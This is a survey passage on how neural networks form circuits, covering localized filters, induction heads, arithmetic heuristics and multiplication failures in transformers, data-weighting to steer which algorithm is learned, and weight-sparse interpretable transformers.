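In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) showed that a fully connected network can learn localized filters from a simple classification task. They made artificial images from smooth random noise and pushed each pixel towards one of two extremes, which left sharp boundaries between light and dark areas. The network had to tell images with small areas from images with large ones.

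With 100 hidden neurons, the network was right more than 98 percent of the time. About half the neurons developed localized filters, centred on different parts of the image. The others had weights made of a few high-frequency waves.

For the control, Ingrosso and Goldt replaced the images with Gaussian noise with the same variance at each pixel and the same correlation between each pair of pixels. This removed only the higher-order structure, including the sharp edges. The network did almost as well, but none of its filters were localized. All its neurons now had weights made up of a few waves.

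This result limits the earlier argument that shift symmetry leads to waves. Both sets of images have the same shift symmetry and the same circulant correlation matrix. The network learns waves when it uses only relationships between pairs of pixels. When it also uses relationships among four pixels at once, the same symmetry allows a small filter that could have formed anywhere in the image.

The network learned these relationships in order. At first, its error matched that of a network trained on the Gaussian images, and the two errors diverged only when the filters began to localize. Ingrosso and Goldt also wrote an equation for a single simplified neuron, with one term for pairs of pixels and another for the structure that Gaussian images lack. Without the second term, the neuron never developed a localized filter.

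### Which departures from Gaussian matter

Lufkin and colleagues worked out the early training of a single ReLU neuron on the same kind of task. For pixels with variance 1 and a large image, the neuron's weights w approximately follow

(2/τ) · dw/dt = φ(r) − (Σ₀ + Σ₁)w

τ sets the speed of training, and Σ₀ and Σ₁ are the covariance matrices of the images with small and large areas. The list r gives the correlation between each pixel and the neuron's total input for images with large areas. The last term limits the size of the weights, and φ controls their shape.

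For Gaussian pixels, φ is a straight line, so a pixel with twice the correlation gets twice the push. If every pixel is either 1 or −1, φ curves upwards, rising from 0.39 at a correlation of 0.45 to 0.96 at 0.9, so doubling the correlation gives about 2.5 times the push. Weights in the part of the image that starts with a small lead therefore pull further ahead. Positions compete here in a similar way to frequencies in modular addition.

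The shape of φ depends mainly on the pixels' excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is 0 for Gaussian pixels, −2 for pixels that are always 1 or −1, and positive when extreme values are common. In simulations with 30 random starts, neurons developed localized filters when the excess kurtosis was clearly negative, and didn't when it was positive. In 26 of 28 runs, the filter peaked at exactly the pixel the equation predicted.

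Non-Gaussian data is therefore not enough to produce localized filters. Lufkin and colleagues prove that a large family of distributions, including some with very frequent extreme values, leads to sinusoidal weights under a mild condition on the correlations. Their explanation also differs from independent component analysis, a relative of sparse coding that looks for any departure from Gaussian statistics. Independent component analysis found localized filters on data with an excess kurtosis of 7.66, while networks trained on data with an excess kurtosis of 3.28 learned sinusoidal weights.

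The Gaussian control and these predictions meet the requirement about changing the data better than almost anything else in this field. They only partly meet the other requirements. Nobody has shown that a network with only wave-shaped filters could do the original task equally well. The equation predicts the filter's position but makes its peak too flat, and it holds only early in training. In networks with many neurons and trainable output weights, some neurons don't localize even when the theory predicts they will.

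A larger gap is that these filters aren't edge detectors, because they respond to a small area but have no preferred angle. Lufkin and colleagues haven't tested their theory on photographs. *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex* reports that models that learn to generate natural images do develop filters with a preferred angle. The preference may therefore come from the photographs or from the training objective.

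### What carries over from modular addition

The most useful ideas from modular addition also apply to circuits with no group behind them. Induction heads and localized filters both depend on measurable statistics of the data, and changing those statistics can prevent them from forming. Both also form in steps. In each case, the growth rate of some quantity rises more than proportionally with its size, so small initial differences can determine which head becomes strongest or where a filter forms, just as they determine a neuron's frequency in modular addition.

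Unlike the circuits for group tasks, these circuits have no exact formula for their weights. No counterpart of the margin theorem shows that the induction head or the localized filter is the best solution to its task. For filters, researchers have to solve the equation numerically to see the shape.

Muşat and colleagues come closest to a formula for the weights of an induction head, using a symmetry in their data. Copying a label involves no group, but their random vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, which reduces the weights to 19 numbers. Words in real text have no such symmetry, since some are far more common than others and many have related meanings. When Muşat and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on randomly generated pairs, its weights still had roughly the predicted pattern, but nobody has derived the weights of an induction head in a model trained on text.

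## Arithmetic that networks fail to learn, and changing training to change the circuit

Networks successfully form circuits such as clocks, induction heads and localized filters. Edelman and colleagues point out that transformers trained on standard arithmetic don't by default learn an algorithm that also works on new kinds of examples. They ask whether an explanation of the successes could also explain such failures. With a good explanation, we should also know how to change training so that a different circuit forms.

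### Columns and carries

In school multiplication, each column collects the products of the digit pairs that belong there and adds the carry from the column to its right. The last digit of this running sum goes into the answer, and the rest is carried to the next column. For 123 × 456, the columns are:

| | Units | Tens | Hundreds | Thousands | Ten thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of products | 18 | 27 | 28 | 13 | 4 |
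| Carry in | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Running sum | 18 | 28 | 30 | 16 | 5 |
| Digit of the answer | 8 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The product of 123 and 456 is 56,088. If we change 456 to 457, the product becomes 56,211, so changing one units digit changes the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer.

A network learning modular addition takes each number as one symbol and can train on a large share of the table, which has 12,769 entries for p = 113. In this task, there are 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so the network trains on only a tiny share of them and has to build the answer from smaller steps. Each digit of the answer can also depend on every digit pair to its right, and the chain of carries grows with the length of the numbers.

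The symmetry is also weaker. Moving 1 from b to a leaves a sum unchanged, but it can change every digit the network reads, as when 1999 + 1 becomes 2000 + 0. Products don't have this symmetry. Individual digits still repeat every ten, so waves remain useful for them, but no single circulant table describes the whole problem.

### A bag of heuristics

Language models can avoid some of the carrying by reading a multi-digit number as a single token, as Llama 3 does for any number up to 1,000. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four pretrained language models add, subtract, multiply and divide such numbers.

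Nikankin and colleagues found many neurons that each follow a narrow rule. When Llama 3 8B computes 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each one slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158, and together they usually make it the highest. They call this a bag of heuristics.

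To find these neurons, they replaced each neuron's activity with its activity on a different problem and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 percent of the layer, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. A program then compared each neuron's responses with a list of simple rules, and 91 percent of the neurons matched at least one. Deleting all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers, which had been 95 percent, by an average of 29 points and had less effect on other problems.

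Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. The researchers had expected the model to fail on problems that too few rules cover. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training, the rules accumulated gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method.

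This account may overlap with the evidence that language models add using Fourier features, since high-frequency waves could supply the rules about last digits and low-frequency waves the rules about ranges. Nikankin and colleagues think these waves are only part of the mechanism. They acknowledge that their account depends on a hand-written list of rules, and it covers only numbers that fit in one token.

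They don't explain why training produces these rules. A likely reason is that each rule lowers the loss a little on its own, so gradient descent can add them one at a time. But carrying, like an induction head, needs several parts that are of little use alone.

### What language models can do without tools

Longer numbers make carrying unavoidable. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked language models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer, with 100 problems at each length. Every model that couldn't run code became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which newer models have since replaced.

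Two kinds of error accounted for 63 percent of GPT-5's mistakes, 88 percent of Claude's and 92 percent of Gemini's. In the first, the model shifted one number sideways before adding. GPT-5 processes digits in groups of three, and it was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. In the second, the model carried when a column's total was 9, or failed to carry when it was 10. These carrying errors looked mostly like random, independent mistakes. A random sum of two 100-digit numbers has about 19 columns with a total of 9 or 10, so even a 1 percent chance of error in each would make about one answer in six wrong.

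Multiplication is harder. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), without written reasoning most models get over 90 percent of three-digit multiplications right, but even frontier models can't do five-digit ones. Models can multiply much longer numbers when they write out the steps. In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 of their answers right, including products of two nine-digit numbers. But they may have worked through intermediate steps, visibly or not, before answering, so the test doesn't show that they can multiply such numbers in one step.

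Writing out steps only helps if each step is small enough. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes small models that learned to split a multiplication into simple products and then add them all in one line, but got none of the multi-digit test problems right. For 983 × 43, a model correctly found 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9, then gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269.

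### Why training misses the middle digits

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compared two transformers of the same design, one that fails at multiplication and one that succeeds. Both had two layers with four attention heads each, and both learned from 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, written with the units digit first.

The first network was trained only on the problems and their answers. It got about 81 percent of the digits right but less than 1 percent of whole answers. A network with 12 layers did no better. The second network was trained with implicit chain-of-thought, in which the training text at first includes the written working. After each pass through the data, Bai and colleagues removed eight more tokens of the working, until only the problem and answer were left. This network got every test problem right, so the architecture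 can represent a solution that ordinary training didn't find.

In the successful network, each first-layer attention head attended to a pair of digits and stored information about their product at an earlier position. The second layer collected the products that each answer digit needed. A linear regression could predict the running sum from this network's hidden activity much more accurately than from the failing network's. The successful network also placed the even digits at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of another, a shape made of waves with periods of 2 and 5. The failing network trained on the same products but showed no clear pattern, so repeating digits in the data were not enough to produce Fourier features in the final layer.

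During ordinary training, the network quickly learned the units, tens and leading digits, and later the hundreds. It never learned the four digits between the hundreds and the leading digit. Bai and colleagues conclude that it was stuck at a local optimum that lacked the necessary connections between distant digits.

A short calculation suggests why the middle digits are difficult. The thousands digit depends on four products and a carry. Suppose a network has no information about one of the products but has everything else it needs. Its best guess is that the missing product ends in 0, which is true for only 27 percent of random digit pairs. With two products missing, the best guess is right 14.5 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A partly built circuit therefore lowers the loss very little, much as knowing three of the four relevant inputs doesn't help in a parity task. The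 last digit is easier because it depends mostly on the rough size of the product.

This explanation fits small networks better than large pretrained ones. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes findings that language models also struggle with middle digits but find the leading digit of a product more easily than the units digit, even though the units digit depends on only one pair of digits. Rules about the size of the answer, like the ones in Llama 3, would produce this pattern.

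Bai and colleagues used their findings to change how the network was trained. They attached a linear regression to two attention heads in the second layer to predict the running sum, and penalized the network during training for errors in that prediction. With this auxiliary loss, the same small network reached 99 percent accuracy without writing out intermediate steps. It learned the outer digits first and then worked inwards.

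This is a good test because the repair came from a specific diagnosis. However, the diagnosis came from analyzing a working network, and no theory of training had predicted it. The auxiliary loss also supplies the correct running sum for every column, which the network has to discover for itself in ordinary training. The result shows that the network can learn the task when training supplies these sums, but not that distance between digits was the main obstacle.

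### Spaces, grids and other repairs

A much smaller change, putting a space between the digits, can also work. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers on a million products of four-digit numbers, with no written working and the leading digit first. Three runs with spaces got 89, 80 and 78 percent of answers right, while a single run without them got 1 percent.

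A transformer predicts each token from the position before it. In the spaced format, the position before each answer digit holds only a space, so the network can use it to prepare that digit. Satariyan and colleagues found that the activity there formed a ring, and that the angle around the ring gave the carry into the column. To test this, they replaced the activity at one space with activity from another problem. The two problems had different carries into that column but nearly always the same sum of products within it. When they did this for the thousands digit just before the last layer, the digit changed to the one implied by the new carry in 84 percent of cases. The effect was much weaker in some other columns. The experiment also doesn't show whether the ring represents the carry or the whole running sum, because changing one changes the other by the same amount.

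This repair was found by trial and error. Satariyan and colleagues suspect that spaces help because the network no longer has to represent one digit and predict the next at the same position. But spaces also add positions at which the network can compute, and may help it line up columns. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers propose putting spaces only in the question or only in the answer, and using a different filler symbol.

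*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues that multiplication doesn't require connections between distant digits. Wei puts the product of every pair of binary digits in a grid, and a network with 321 weights repeatedly updates each cell from its immediate neighbours. Products move diagonally into their columns, and carries move one cell at a time. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, the network got every test problem right, even with 4,096 digits.

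This shows that the dependence on distant digits comes partly from how we write and process the numbers. It is weaker evidence of how networks discover multiplication, because Wei supplied the grid of products and trained the network on individual steps of the correct procedure. Transformers given the same grid also learned the individual steps perfectly, but failed when they had to repeat them on larger grids. Wei also reports that Qiu and colleagues raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0 to 99.9 percent by carefully combining changes to training. Such changes include reversing the answer, adding layers, moving from short to long problems and balancing the examples.

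Training a model towards a sensible method can also make it less accurate. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports this result for small sets of added weights, each trained to favour a particular method, such as multiplying in columns or splitting numbers into parts.

### Choosing data to choose an algorithm

The multiplication repairs made a failing network succeed. A harder test is to choose which of two circuits a network learns when both fit the training data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, do this using singular learning theory. In that theory, when two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower local learning coefficient is favoured.

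Their networks had to decide whether a sequence of brackets was correctly nested. A network could check the nesting, or it could only count whether there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The two methods disagree on sequences such as "))((", but the training data contained none of these, so either method would get every training example right. Earlier experiments had found that the architecture, regularization and random initialization all affect how often networks learn each method.

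Wang and Murfet measured how giving each training example slightly more weight would change the coefficient of each solution. Giving more weight to sequences such as "(())))", which are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, would raise the coefficient of the nesting solution but hardly change that of the counting solution. Wang and Murfet predicted that adding such sequences would make more networks count. Both methods reject these sequences, so the new examples don't show which method is right.

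They trained 100 new networks on each dataset and tested them on the sequences that a network gets right if it checks nesting but wrong if it counts.

| Training data | Average accuracy where the methods disagree |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More sequences that are almost nested | 0.4% |
| More sequences with almost equal counts | 49.7% |

When the training data included more sequences that were almost nested, all 100 networks learned to count, as predicted. Adding sequences with almost equal counts was supposed to raise the counting solution's coefficient and so favour nesting. More networks did learn nesting, as predicted, but the coefficients of both solutions fell, and the nesting solution's fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for a calculation that assumes tiny changes.

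This is the best evidence so far that the local learning coefficient can help predict which circuit training selects, not just describe the circuit afterwards. But the measurements come from networks that have already learned one solution or the other, so the method couldn't have predicted the counting solution before anyone had seen it.

Wang and Murfet also applied the method to the induction circuit in a small language model with two attention layers. They measured how each attention head would respond to a slight change in the weight of each training token. One pattern in these measurements linked the induction circuit to tokens that continue a repeated sequence. Induction heads almost never formed when those tokens were ignored during training. Weighting the tokens two or four times as heavily made the heads form sooner, and the models with fourfold weighting often had three induction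 heads instead of one or two. Theory predicted the direction of the change here too, but this test is less demanding because anyone who knew what an induction head does could have guessed that it needs repeated sequences.

### Forcing most weights to be zero

Researchers can also restrict the weights themselves. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this to obtain circuits that people can follow. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every update, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened this limit gradually until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

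They then gave each model 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many neurons and other parts as they could while keeping the loss low. The circuits that remained had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary model with the same loss on code. Part of this difference may arise because they removed whole neurons and channels but not individual connections. An ordinary model's circuit therefore includes every small weight between the parts that remain.

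The quotation-mark circuit had only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes the two kinds, and an attention head copies the kind to the end of the text. Another circuit determines how many brackets are needed to close a list by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list should dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

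Sparse models have simpler circuits, but they need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser simplifies its circuits but makes it worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both simplicity and prediction, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can explain many of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary models.

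Gao and colleagues expected simpler circuits because a neuron with few connections can't easily spread one concept over many places. But this reasoning isn't enough to predict which circuit will form or how much smaller it will be. The limit on connections also rules out most settings of the weights, whereas weight decay only penalizes some more than others. A simple circuit in a sparse model therefore doesn't show that an ordinary model would have learned the same one.

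Gao and colleagues connected sparse models to an existing ordinary model by training the sparse models together with extra layers that translate activity between the two. When they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to end double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. They describe these results as preliminary and tested only two simple tasks.
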